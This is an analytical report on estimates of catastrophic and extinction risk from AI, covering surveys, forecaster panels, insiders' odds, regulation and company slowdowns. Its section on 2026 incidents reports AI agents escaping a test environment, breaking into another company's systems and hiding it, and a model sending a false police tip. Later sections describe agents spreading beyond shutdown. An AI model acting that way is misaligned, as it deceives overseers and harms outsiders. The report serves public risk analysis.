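Two months later the Center for AI Safety, an American research group, published the one-sentence *Statement on AI Extinction Risk*. Its signatories wanted the world to treat the risk of human extinction from AI as a global priority, along with pandemics and nuclear war. Bengio signed again. Other signatories included Geoffrey Hinton, who later won a Nobel prize for his work on neural networks, and the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The center said that people found it difficult to voice concern about the most severe risks, and that it hoped a short text would help.

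The signatories asked for the risk of extinction to be treated as a priority but didn't say how probable it was. Someone who put the chance at 1 percent could sign, as could someone who put it at 50 percent.

Governments followed in November at a summit at Bletchley Park in England, where the European Union and twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, signed the Bletchley Declaration. They recognised a potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm", whether deliberate or unintentional, from the most capable models. They did not mention extinction, and they gave no odds either.

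These documents easily pass the strict test of visibility because they are dated, knowledgeable people signed them, and governments took notice. The public has since noticed too. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), a September poll, found that most Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it. In the Institute for Security and Technology's *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence*, most respondents expected AI roughly as general as human intelligence within a few years.

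People see the danger much more clearly in outline than in detail, though. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*, from September 2026, describes "doom" as a catch-all for people designing biological weapons with AI's help, a system that deceives its overseers and copies itself, and AI that improves AI faster than anyone can follow. Experts disagree about whether an AI catastrophe will happen, as well as how and when, whereas the main unknown about a Cascadia earthquake is its date.

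### What AI researchers say when asked

The most quoted estimate comes from the research group AI Impacts, which in autumn 2023 surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences or in a leading journal. The group asked 1,321 of them, chosen at random, how likely future AI advances were to cause human extinction or a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 5 percent. The mean was higher, at 16.2 percent, because a minority gave very high figures.

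The question had no deadline, so a researcher who feared extinction in 2040 and one who feared it in 2900 could both have answered 5 percent. The answers were also somewhat inconsistent. AI Impacts asked another random group a narrower question, about extinction or disempowerment because humans can't control advanced AI. The wider question includes every such case, so its median should have been at least as high, but the narrower question had the higher median, at 10 percent.

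The format of a question can matter even more. Few people have practice telling a small probability from a tiny one. In a survey that the Forecasting Research Institute published in 2023, the median estimate of the chance of human extinction by 2100 was 5 percent when people answered with a percentage, and about one in 15 million when they answered with one chance in some number.

Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* objects to how AI Impacts framed its survey question, and reports critics' concern that speculation about the far future distracts from discrimination, privacy and workers' rights. AI Impacts' *FAQ*, published in October 2025, replies that misunderstandings have led people to underestimate how robust the method is. The question's lack of a deadline is a more serious problem for judging whether the threat is probable.

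Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* describes a survey in which a University College London team asked more than 4,000 researchers in over 90 countries an open-ended question about what worried them most about AI. Existential risk was not their main worry. This is compatible with the AI Impacts result, since someone who gives extinction a 5 percent chance may well worry more about a harm that is already happening.

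Estimates also depend on who is asked. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) put a version of the AI Impacts question to people who had come to a talk at Harvard about AI and extinction. Their mean estimate before the talk was 50.5 percent, but people who attend such a talk are not representative of any wider group.

*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) collected answers to the same question from 241 language models. These models learn from human writing, including many articles about these surveys, so the result is more a summary of what people have written than an independent estimate.

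### Forecasters against experts

The Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in 2022 in which AI experts debated for months with superforecasters, people with excellent records at predicting world events. In the results, published in 2023, the median AI expert gave human extinction from AI by 2100 a 3 percent chance, and the median superforecaster gave it 0.38 percent. Neither group changed its estimates much during the debate.

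The Forecasting Research Institute then brought together 22 people who disagreed especially strongly. *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* reports that the worried group, all specialists, put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20 percent, while the sceptics, mostly superforecasters, put it at 0.12 percent. The groups were much closer on the chance of some terrible outcome from AI within 1,000 years, which the sceptics put at about 30 percent and the worried group at about 40 percent. Much of their disagreement was therefore about how soon the danger would arrive.

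Superforecasters deserve some deference on politics and economics, but their record on AI was poor. In the 2022 tournament, they gave a 2.3 percent chance that AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the experts gave 8.6 percent. AI reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025. Anyone who expects capable AI later than it comes will also expect its dangers later, though underestimating AI's progress in mathematics doesn't prove that the superforecasters underestimated the danger.

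### The panels of 2025 and 2026

Newer studies estimate the chance of a catastrophe by a specific date. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts in late 2025 to estimate the chance that each of 24 kinds of AI risk would cause a catastrophe by late 2030. The study used the Delphi method, in which participants answer anonymously over several rounds, read one another's reasons and may revise their answers.

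The panel put that chance at 10 percent or more for 18 of the 24 if governments and companies added no new safeguards. Its estimates were 21.5 percent for AI with dangerous capabilities, such as deception or weapons design, and 21 percent for people using AI for weapons and cyberattacks. With practical, cost-effective safeguards, both figures fell to 12 percent.

This study set an unusually low threshold for "catastrophe", counting anything that caused more than a million deaths, more than 100 billion dollars of damage, or comparable harm to something like democracy. Hurricane Katrina would meet the damage threshold. Forecasters in earlier tournaments put the chance of an event killing some 800 million people by 2030 at between 0.01 and 0.35 percent. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that their thresholds may not match one another and that the results describe experts' beliefs, not measured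 frequencies. They also warn against combining the 18 risks into one large probability, because the catastrophes would tend to occur together.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports answers from the institute's standing panel, surveyed in May and June 2026. The panel considered a catastrophe in which more than a tenth of the people alive die within five years because of AI. The experts answered for two possible worlds, one in which AI in 2030 is only a capable assistant and another in which it matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical work.

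| By the end of | Slow progress | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

These are medians. Someone who thought the two worlds equally likely, and ignored everything in between, would arrive at about 6 percent by 2100.

The probability the panel assigns to the rapid-progress scenario is harder to determine. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* (2025) presented an earlier result as a 23 percent probability of rapid progress by 2030. Critics noticed that the experts had actually estimated what share of the panel would eventually judge that rapid progress had happened, and the institute corrected its wording. The 23 percent figure also dates from 2025, before a year of very fast progress.

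### Figures from inside the laboratories

In September 2026, after a researcher resigned from Anthropic with a public warning, several well-known people in AI stated or repeated their odds of an AI catastrophe. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, gave the highest-profile estimate, a more than 10 percent chance that humanity will go extinct within a decade. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put the chance of AI causing extinction at 10 percent or more and called that "ridiculously high", according to The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*.

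The table lists some of these figures alongside older ones. Irving's and Williams's figures come from Klainerman's *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026), and Bengio's comes from *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025).

| Person | Event | Chance | Period or condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evan Hubinger | Human extinction | Over 10% | Within a decade |
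| Geoffrey Hinton | Human extinction | 10–20% | Within 30 years, as he put it in 2024 |
| Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic | Things go "really, really badly" | 25% | None |
| Yoshua Bengio (2023) | AI "turns out catastrophic" | 20% | None |
| Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind | Human extinction | About 50% | None |
| Marcus Williams of OpenAI | Human extinction | 70%, reportedly | Within three years, without regulation or a coordinated slowdown |

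These figures measure different things, though newspapers often list them together. Amodei's is for civilisation going badly wrong, which could happen without everyone dying, so it can't be compared with Hubinger's figure for extinction. Only three of the six figures are for an outcome by a specific date.

Those three estimates can at least be converted to annual chances, if we assume the risk is the same every year. Hubinger's 10 percent in ten years is about 1 percent a year, Hinton's range is 0.35 to 0.7 percent, and Williams's 70 percent in three years is 33 percent. So the estimates of people who know the technology well differ by a factor of nearly a hundred. Hubinger's figure is also far above that of the Forecasting Research Institute's experts, who gave a 5 percent chance by 2050, even with rapid progress, to an event that might kill only a tenth of humanity.

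People who lead safety teams know things that outsiders don't, but many chose the job because they were already worried. Axios reports that some commentators took Hubinger's post for fear marketing, with Anthropic weeks away from selling shares to the public. Hinton had left Google by then and had no shares to sell in Anthropic's offering, yet his estimate for extinction overall was at least as high, though it covered a longer period.

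### Why the danger isn't constant from year to year

Assuming the risk stays constant over time is a tolerable simplification for an earthquake fault, but it fits AI poorly because the danger depends on which systems people have built.

Suppose AI can cause extinction only after somebody builds a system that outperforms people at nearly everything. If there is a 40 percent chance of that within ten years, and a 25 percent chance that the system then kills everyone, the combined chance is 10 percent, which matches Hubinger's lower limit. But all of that risk comes after the system is built. Nine safe years before then would be no evidence about the 25 percent, just as Taleb's turkey could learn nothing about Thanksgiving from its first 1,000 meals.

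Paul Christiano, a leading safety researcher who joined OpenAI's board in September 2026, also reasons conditionally. "If we build superintelligence without more robust alignment", he wrote, he expected humans to lose control of it permanently, and most people could then die. Alignment means making an AI system pursue the goals its makers intend. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) quotes him as seeing a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control in the very near term. He gave no number there, but the condition shows where people could intervene. In the example above, halving either the 40 percent or the 25 percent would halve the total.

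The Forecasting Research Institute's medians also imply a changing hazard. Converting them gives these approximate annual chances of an AI catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity:

| Period | Slow progress | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-2026 to 2030 | 0.02% | 0.2% |
| 2031 to 2050 | 0.05% | 0.2% |
| 2051 to 2100 | 0.02% | 0.1% |

If AI progresses rapidly, the experts expect the annual danger to be about twice as high before 2050 as afterwards, presumably because they think a society that survives the first decades of very capable AI will have learned to live with it. A politician who waits for the danger to rise may therefore miss the period when action matters most.

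The timing of that period is also uncertain. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports forecasts of when AI will complete, with an 80 percent success rate, software tasks that take a human expert eight hours. The median forecast was 2028 among superforecasters, 2030 among experts and 2037 among the public. That nine-year range for ordinary office work gives little reason for confidence in any predicted date for superintelligence.

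### What AI agents did in 2026

Until recently, people who warned about loss of control relied mostly on theory and laboratory demonstrations. Then in August 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a closed testing environment and reached the open internet. About 700 AI agents, programs that carry out tasks without step-by-step instructions, broke into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face, and tried to hide what they had done. ABC News' *What are the top threats posed by AI* (2026) reports that they did so to complete the test. Anthropic and Meta disclosed autonomous cyberattacks by their models in the same period, though those models already had internet access.

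In *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026), Anthropic reported further cases, in which its model Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some run by US government agencies. In one case, a model sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders, and the site marked it as spam. Anthropic considered the overall impact minimal.

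Nobody died in any of these incidents, and the agents were not trying to seize power. ABC News reports that in the cyberattacks it describes, the companies had deliberately removed safeguards to find out what the models could do. A sceptic can fairly compare this with crashing a car on purpose to test its seat belts, although these tests also harmed outsiders.

Krystal Jackson of the Institute for Security and Technology told ABC News that vague instructions might lead a swarm to attack hospitals next time. Sauvik Das, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, thought existential risk gets far more media attention than its likelihood warrants.

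The incidents should perhaps change estimates of a permanent loss of control less than the headlines suggest, because someone who expects humanity to cope with AI would also expect some accidents on the way. Suppose a person had put the danger at 10 percent, and thought incidents like these were 90 percent likely if humanity was heading for disaster and 60 percent likely if it wasn't. That person should now put the danger at about 14 percent.

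The incidents are much stronger evidence for the narrower claim, still a forecast before 2026, that AI agents can do serious unauthorised things their makers did not intend and did not stop in time.

### Arguments that the danger is low, unknowable or gradual

Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan (November 2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, accept that AI will transform society and that its abilities will keep growing quickly. They don't rule out that AI will automate AI research, but they doubt that its effects will come as fast as its abilities grow. A hospital or a power company has to change its procedures and retrain its staff before a new system can do much there, and organisations are slow at this. They also see a widening gap between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones, and running a country after taking it over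 would be a very open-ended task.

Narayanan and Kapoor had made a related case in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*. One of their examples is a tool from the health-software company Epic for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. The tool looked good in testing but failed on real patients, because it relied partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which are used to treat sepsis. Failures like that give hospitals a reason to be careful with the next product, which limits how much harm AI can do in hospitals.

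This argument is good for harm that comes through people who choose to use AI. It is weaker for attacks and escapes, which can harm victims who never adopted the AI, as with Hugging Face, which had not installed OpenAI's agents.

In 2024 Narayanan and Kapoor also argued that estimates of existential risk from AI are too unreliable to guide policy. An insurer can count past fires and an engineer can calculate when a beam will break, but nobody has a record of past extinctions caused by AI or a tested theory of how one would happen, so the estimates are intuitions expressed as numbers. The spread from 0.12 to 70 percent supports their argument, but it doesn't support a low estimate, because nobody can know that the risk is negligible without knowing the odds.

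Blake Richards, Blaise Agüera y Arcas and colleagues argued in *The Illusion of AI's Existential Risk* (Noema, July 2023) that AI is unlikely to cause human extinction because it depends on people for electricity, chips, mining and repairs. A system that wiped out humanity would soon stop working, so a very intelligent one that wanted to survive would have good reason to keep people alive. They compared this relationship to the one between species that need each other.

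Their argument holds only while machines can't run those industries themselves, so it concerns when a catastrophe could happen. It also assumes that the system plans for its own survival. A terrorist's AI-designed virus would not need electricity after its release, and an agent pursuing a badly specified goal may not plan far enough ahead to protect what it depends on. Even if an AI did depend on people, that wouldn't protect their freedom, just as farmers' dependence on cows doesn't keep the cows free.

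In *Algorithmic Black Swans*, the law professor Noam Kolt argues that regulators concentrate on familiar AI harms, such as biased lending decisions, and overlook rare, society-wide ones, which he classes as black swans, Taleb's term. He recommends preparing for these and compares them to COVID-19, which Taleb refused to call a black swan. By 2026 so many people had described an AI catastrophe that the general danger could hardly count as a black swan for them. The term still suits the specific form a catastrophe takes, because it may be one that nobody has listed.

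In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh questions the assumption that an AI catastrophe would be a single disaster. She distinguishes a decisive catastrophe, in which a superintelligent system overwhelms humanity more or less at once, from an accumulative one. In the accumulative scenario, manipulation, cyberattacks, surveillance and economic shocks gradually weaken institutions until a crisis that a healthy society would have survived causes a collapse.

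Wucker's account of 2008, in which several visible dangers combined, fits the accumulative version well. There are also probability estimates for some of its parts. The experts on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel gave about a 25 percent chance that, if AI progresses rapidly, at least two of the eight large economies that are now democracies will be authoritarian by 2040. But no one has shown how to calculate the chance that such troubles add up to a permanent collapse, and societies have recovered from terrible combinations of them before. Gradual harm also gives people time to correct it, if they notice it.

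### Jobs

Monahan's (2024) commentary for Fortune, *We asked the world's leading experts and employers*, concluded that a herd of grey rhinos was heading for the world of work. Of the four dangers, job disruption has the best claim to being highly probable. It is also visible, since CBS News found that Americans were concerned about AI taking jobs.

It is doubtful whether AI's effect on work will be large enough to count. AI has already changed the way many people work, so it is safe to predict that it will have done so by 2030. Unemployment above 15 percent in most rich countries by 2030 would be a disaster, but that is a much riskier prediction, and Wucker's "certain" doesn't cover it. Job losses could also ruin particular trades or towns while barely affecting national figures. For people in those trades, AI is already a grey rhino, and no longer an unidentified one. Saeri and colleagues'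 experts gave inequality and unemployment together an 11 percent chance of reaching their threshold for catastrophe by 2030, even with sensible safeguards. But that threshold was 100 billion dollars, so their estimate is little guide to the chance of mass unemployment.

### Attacks by people using AI

AI-assisted crime is clearly probable. Cybercrime losses reported to the FBI roughly doubled between 2022 and 2025, to nearly $21 billion, though not all of them involved AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's experts expected losses of $46 billion in 2031 if AI progresses slowly and $70 billion if it progresses rapidly.

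Larger events are less likely. The same experts gave a 62 percent chance that by 2050 a single AI-driven event, whether an attack or an accident, will kill at least 50 people or do 100 billion dollars of damage. Superforecasters gave it 70 percent and the public 35. By comparison, the estimates for an event that kills a tenth of humanity were 1 to 5 percent. The event that experts and superforecasters consider probable could be as small as a bad coach crash.

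Biological attacks fall in the middle. For the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, 46 experts and 22 forecasters estimated the chance that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. The median expert estimate was 0.3 percent, or 1.5 percent if language models could match a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory problem-solving. Most experts thought models wouldn't reach that level until after 2030, but testing with the institute's partners showed that one already had in 2025.

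At 1.5 percent a year, such an epidemic has a 14 percent chance within ten years and a 53 percent chance within fifty. With safeguards on the models and mandatory screening of orders for synthetic DNA, the experts' estimate fell to 0.4 percent a year, or 4 percent in ten years. This is the AI danger that most resembles a natural pandemic. It is large and visible, becomes probable over a few decades, and has specific remedies.

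### Loss of control

People have already lost control of AI agents for short periods, as OpenAI did in 2026. More such incidents are highly probable, because companies are giving agents more work and more access. Most will probably do limited damage.

In Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026), Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, describes an intermediate case in which agents earn money, buy their own computing power and spread across networks until nobody can shut them down. He calls a genuine loss of control "entirely possible if we do not act". Such agents might be a lasting nuisance, like computer viruses, or might lead to something far worse.

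The evidence doesn't settle whether AI will cause a permanent loss of human control over the whole world, but it doesn't justify complacency either. Saeri and colleagues' panel gave AI misalignment a 17 percent chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030 without new safeguards and 9 percent with them, but a costly accident would meet their definition, so these figures don't estimate the chance of a permanent loss of control. Wucker's label "unidentified rhino" fits this risk best, because experts can see that more capable agents are coming but can't yet say whether they will cause a series of manageable accidents or the end of human authority.

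### Extinction

Human extinction from AI is improbable by nearly every survey or panel estimate. Even Hubinger, who puts it at 10 percent, may well expect people to survive the decade. Individuals such as Irving and Williams give higher estimates, but they are a small minority, and nobody can check their reasoning against past cases. The threat of extinction is visible and as large as a threat can be, but it isn't highly probable, as a grey rhino must be, unless one trusts the most pessimistic experts over all the others.

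Whether a catastrophe is more likely than not matters less for policy than for the definition of a grey rhino. Saeri and colleagues note that many risk management frameworks would treat a 10 percent chance of catastrophe within five years as intolerable. Axios makes the same point by arguing that nobody would board an aeroplane whose maker gave it a one-in-ten chance of disaster. The comparison is slightly unfair, because passengers can take another flight and AI may also save lives. But it shows why a risk can be worth acting on even if the catastrophe probably won't happen.

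Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real and what should we do about them*, by contrast, accepts that protection against highly capable AI will become necessary, but recommends that policymakers spend most of their limited time on more pressing harms. That would be sensible if the dangerous systems were decades away and the protection quick to build, but it would leave very little time to build that protection if the systems could arrive within a few years.

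A break-even calculation shows that even a low probability of catastrophe can justify a large effort. In the milder catastrophe, AI kills a tenth of humanity, or about 800 million people. The calculation values each life at 1 million dollars, well below the figure rich countries use in road safety decisions. A programme that costs 100 billion dollars a year and cuts the danger by a tenth is then worth its cost if the annual chance of the catastrophe is above 0.125 percent. With rapid progress, the experts' medians imply about 0.2 percent a year until 2050, so the programme is worth its cost. With slow progress, they imply at most 0.05 percent, so it is not. If the same programme cost only 10 billion dollars a year, it would be worth its cost in both cases. The weakest figure in this calculation is the one-tenth cut in danger, because nobody has measured how far any safety programme would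 reduce it.

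## What has been done about AI since the 2023 warnings, and which stage that is

A threat is no longer a grey rhino once people are dealing with it, however frightening it may be. Since the public warnings of 2023, governments have founded testing institutes, passed laws and obtained promises from AI companies. Whether governments are still neglecting the danger depends on what these measures make companies do.

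### Laws and promises

| Measure | What companies have to do | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| British and American testing institutes, founded 2023 | Nothing, but leading companies let the institutes test their models | None |
| Seoul commitments, May 2024 | Publish plans for handling severe risks, as sixteen companies promised | None |
| EU AI Act, in force in stages since August 2024 | Assess and reduce severe risks from the most capable models, protect them from theft and report serious incidents | Up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover |
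| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, keep to it and report serious incidents, normally within 15 days | Up to 1 million dollars per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act, due in January 2027 | Much the same, with 72 hours to report an incident | Up to 1 million dollars, or 3 million for a repeat |
| White House Accord on Super Intelligence, September 2026 | Set up internal controls, audits and board oversight | None |

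The European law has the strongest rules. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing its rules on high-risk uses, such as recruitment and credit scoring, from August 2026 until as late as December 2027. But the proposal did not change the duties in the table, so it is weak evidence that Europe is neglecting catastrophic risk.

In 2024, California's legislature passed a tougher bill than SB 53. It would have required developers of the largest models to be able to shut them down, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, partly because he thought a law based on a model's size could give people a false sense of security. SB 53, which he signed a year later, also depends on size. It covers models trained with more than 10^26 calculations, so a company with a more efficient training method could build an equally dangerous model below the threshold. The maximum fine under SB 53 is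 $1 million per violation, while the maximum European fine for a company with annual sales of $50 billion would be $1.5 billion. Even so, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has cited the California and New York laws as early templates, according to Quartz.

The federal government has relied mainly on promises. President Biden issued an executive order in October 2023 that required companies to report their largest training runs, but President Trump revoked it on his first day back in office. On 29 September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House accord, a one-page pact that Trump called "morally binding" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*).

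The accord had no dates until early December, when the companies and the White House agreed on some. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists them:

| Deadline | What each company has promised |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an outside auditor, and announce a timetable for technical safety controls |
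| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls, and aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance |

A company could meet all the December deadlines without changing a single model. It could also hire an auditor and let the work take two years, because the commitments set no deadline for finishing an audit. The dates still let outsiders check whether the companies have kept their word. The White House is considering giving the accord legal force, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*.

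### Three bills in Congress

Congress had not passed a law on the most advanced AI by 4 December 2026. Committees approved eleven AI bills over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

But the proposals have become much stronger. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) described a June draft that would have overridden state AI laws for three years. The first version of the FRONTIER Act followed in July, with provisions for audits, incident reports and assessments of catastrophic risk. Its sponsors still wanted national standards to replace differing state rules, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026).

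*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three proposals under consideration in December. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, let the government block dangerous models, and leave stronger state laws in place.

| Proposal | Who would check the models | What sets it apart |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, revised | Independent organisations | No binding federal safety standards |
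| MONITOR Act | Independent organisations | A company needs approval before it releases an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft | Government evaluators inside the companies | The government could limit how fast capabilities grow, and developers would be liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties |

The SAFE AI Act is the strongest of the three and the only one with a Republican backer. Most of its rules would apply only 18 months after it became law, but the commerce secretary would almost immediately get the power to order an emergency halt.

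Hashim and colleagues also say that approval before release is, in effect, how the Trump administration already works. If so, the government has more influence than its formal powers suggest. But an informal practice gives companies no published standard to meet, and a later administration could drop it.

### Money and grades

It is hard to find out how much companies spend on preventing a catastrophe. They don't publish comparable figures, and training a model to follow instructions makes it both safer and easier to sell, so a company could count the cost as either safety or product development.

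AI safety appears to get a small share of the money and research that go into AI. Britain's institute had an annual budget of about 66 million pounds (some 90 million dollars) in 2025. Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta together invested roughly 400 billion dollars that year, much of it in data centres for AI. Basu reports that OpenAI was seeking at least 30 billion dollars from private investors in September 2026. That would fund the British institute for more than 300 years at its 2025 budget. Georgetown University's Emerging Technology Observatory found that about 2 percent of AI papers published between 2017 and 2022 were about safety.

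Broken promises are better evidence of neglect than a lopsided ratio, since even airlines, which are very safe, spend far more on fuel than on investigating accidents. In July 2023 OpenAI promised to devote a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then to research on controlling AI much smarter than people. Less than a year later it disbanded the team responsible, and Fortune reported that the team had never received that share.

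The Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 letter calling for a pause, published grades for eight AI companies in December 2025. Its panel of outside experts gave Anthropic and OpenAI a C+ and Google DeepMind a C. The other five got a D or D−. No company got more than a D for its plans to control AI at least as capable as humans.

An organisation that wants a pause may choose strict criteria, and the grades are now a year old. But at least one insider, Evan Hubinger, has made the same criticism. Axios reports that in September 2026 he said Anthropic still had no plan for keeping superintelligence under human control.

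### Applying the break-even test

For any one safety measure, the break-even test compares the yearly cost with

saving per year = annual chance × damage × share of the danger removed

If a life is valued at 1 million dollars, an AI catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity would do 800 trillion dollars of damage. Experts put its annual chance at 0.2 percent in the Forecasting Research Institute's rapid scenario and 0.05 percent in its slow one, so someone who thinks the two scenarios equally likely would put it at 0.125 percent.

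If a system of mandatory tests, audits and resident evaluators cost 5 billion dollars a year, including the companies' own costs, and removed just 1 percent of the danger, it would save 10 billion dollars a year on average, twice its cost. If AI progresses slowly, it would save only 4 billion, slightly less than it costs. It would break even if the annual chance of the catastrophe were about 1 in 1,600.

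A slowdown is much more expensive, because it delays the benefits of AI as well as the dangers. About 60 million people die each year. If more capable AI would prevent a tenth of those deaths, getting it a year later would mean 6 million more deaths, a loss of 6 trillion dollars on the same valuation. To be worthwhile, the delay would have to cut the total chance of the catastrophe by 0.75 percentage points. With rapid progress, that means reducing the experts' 5 percent chance by 2050 to 4.25 percent, which seems achievable if researchers use the year well. With slow progress, it means reducing a 1 percent chance to 0.25 percent, which is a lot to expect from one year.

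Nobody has measured the costs or the effects on the danger, so both are assumptions. But cheap mandatory checks would be justified even if they reduced the danger only slightly, so the claim that the United States is neglecting them is easier to defend than the claim that it is neglecting a slowdown.

### September 2026

The argument over a slowdown became public in September. Early that month Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had previously worked at OpenAI, resigned from Anthropic and accused the leading AI companies of "gambling with our lives" in a post on X that received over 110 million views. Hubinger publicly supported Coxon, writing that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans". Axios described the reaction as an "online panic".

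On 12 September, Amodei called on the industry to slow down. His essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), gives two reasons. The first is that AI had been improving drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because companies were using AI to build its successors. The second is that OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face's systems that summer, which Amodei thought every AI company should treat as its own failure. He warned that within six to twelve months, a similar but more capable swarm of agents could take over the internet with a lasting network of hijacked computers, and might do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

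Amodei proposed that AI companies give outside evaluators nearly the same access as employees, that companies in democracies agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, and that governments try to coordinate with authoritarian states such as China. Anthropic committed to giving evaluators that access without waiting for anyone else.

He also said he had thought a pause made little sense in 2023 because models of that time could not act coherently in the world or deceive people very well, so researchers would have had little to learn from them. He thinks an extra year or two would be valuable now because current models give researchers so much to study. It is sensible to judge any delay by what people would do with the time. But safety researchers might have used a pause in 2023 to build tests and train more people, and a company that is now ahead has less to lose from a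 slower race.

Three months earlier, in *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026), Amodei described the more modest measures Anthropic and other safety advocates had supported until then, such as transparency laws and limits on chip exports. He wrote that these were not enough but had felt like all that was possible.

Other companies' leaders responded within days. Elon Musk, the founder of xAI, wrote "Dario is right". *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments* (Gibson, 2026) reports that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, told employees the company was considering slowing down. Altman also acknowledged that AI could go "very badly", according to ABC News. OpenAI had just delayed its Astra model to strengthen the safeguards. The delay cannot have been very long, because the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis was testing an updated version by November.

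### Whether AI risk is still neglected

After that month, it was hard to argue that people were ignoring AI risk. The heads of three leading AI companies had warned about it, the president had called them and their rivals to the White House, and millions of people were discussing the chance of extinction. Few threats get nearly as much attention. Tuberculosis, which kills 1.3 million people a year, gets far less. Sceptics such as Sauvik Das think existential risk from AI already gets too much attention.

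There is also a reasonable case that governments have acted fairly quickly. The European Union's law came into force less than two years after OpenAI released ChatGPT. Waiting to see what a new technology does can also help a government avoid writing rules for the wrong danger, which is an easy mistake to make, as the weaknesses of a law based on a model's size show.

Given all this, "neglected" is a poor description of AI risk as a topic, but a risk can get a lot of attention without being dealt with. Greece's creditors talked about its debt constantly and still reached a deal only at the last minute. The people who signed the 2023 statement wanted the world to make reducing the risk of extinction from AI a priority, and by December 2026 the main American response was a voluntary pact under which companies would write their own standards.

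Neglect also varies by measure and place. Europe has binding rules for the most capable models, though its regulators have barely begun to enforce them. The United States, home to most of the leading companies, has no federal equivalent. Anyone who puts the annual chance of a catastrophe well above 1 in 1,600, and thinks mandatory checks would do at least a little good, should conclude that the country is still neglecting such checks. Someone who puts the chance far lower can reasonably disagree.

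### The companies

Anthropic and OpenAI are mostly in the muddling stage. Their leaders accept that the threat is real and that their own products cause it, but they have given several reasons for not slowing down much yet.

Anthropic has at least taken some steps that slow its work. Stanton (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* that the company now waits 14 days after training a model before letting it do research to improve future models. If each model would otherwise take three months to help produce its successor, the wait would lengthen the cycle by about 15 percent. Anthropic also postponed training its next model from November to January to improve its security and alignment. Both delays are far shorter than the extra year or two that Amodei said would greatly reduce the risk.

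Competition limits what one company can achieve by waiting. If two companies would each build a dangerous system in 24 months and one delays by six months, the first such system still arrives in 24 months. Amodei wrote that a single company's defection could put the public at risk.

Money is another obstacle. By late September Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public at a valuation that could exceed 2 trillion dollars. Basu reports that its leaked prospectus warned investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". American companies have to disclose serious risks before they sell shares, so the warning doesn't prove that Anthropic's managers are alarmed, but it would make it hard for them to deny the danger later. Altman said that OpenAI would postpone its share sale until it could "make confident safety decisions". That spares OpenAI the pressure of a daily share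 price, though private investors who put in 30 billion dollars will also expect a return.

Competition law is also an obstacle for the companies, because it generally forbids rivals from agreeing to hold back their products, which usually hurts customers. On 18 September, six days after Amodei's essay, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that their leaders' public support for slowing down amounted to an illegal agreement (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*). Amodei had asked the government for a narrow exemption for safety talks, while Altman had said that safety work didn't need to wait for one.

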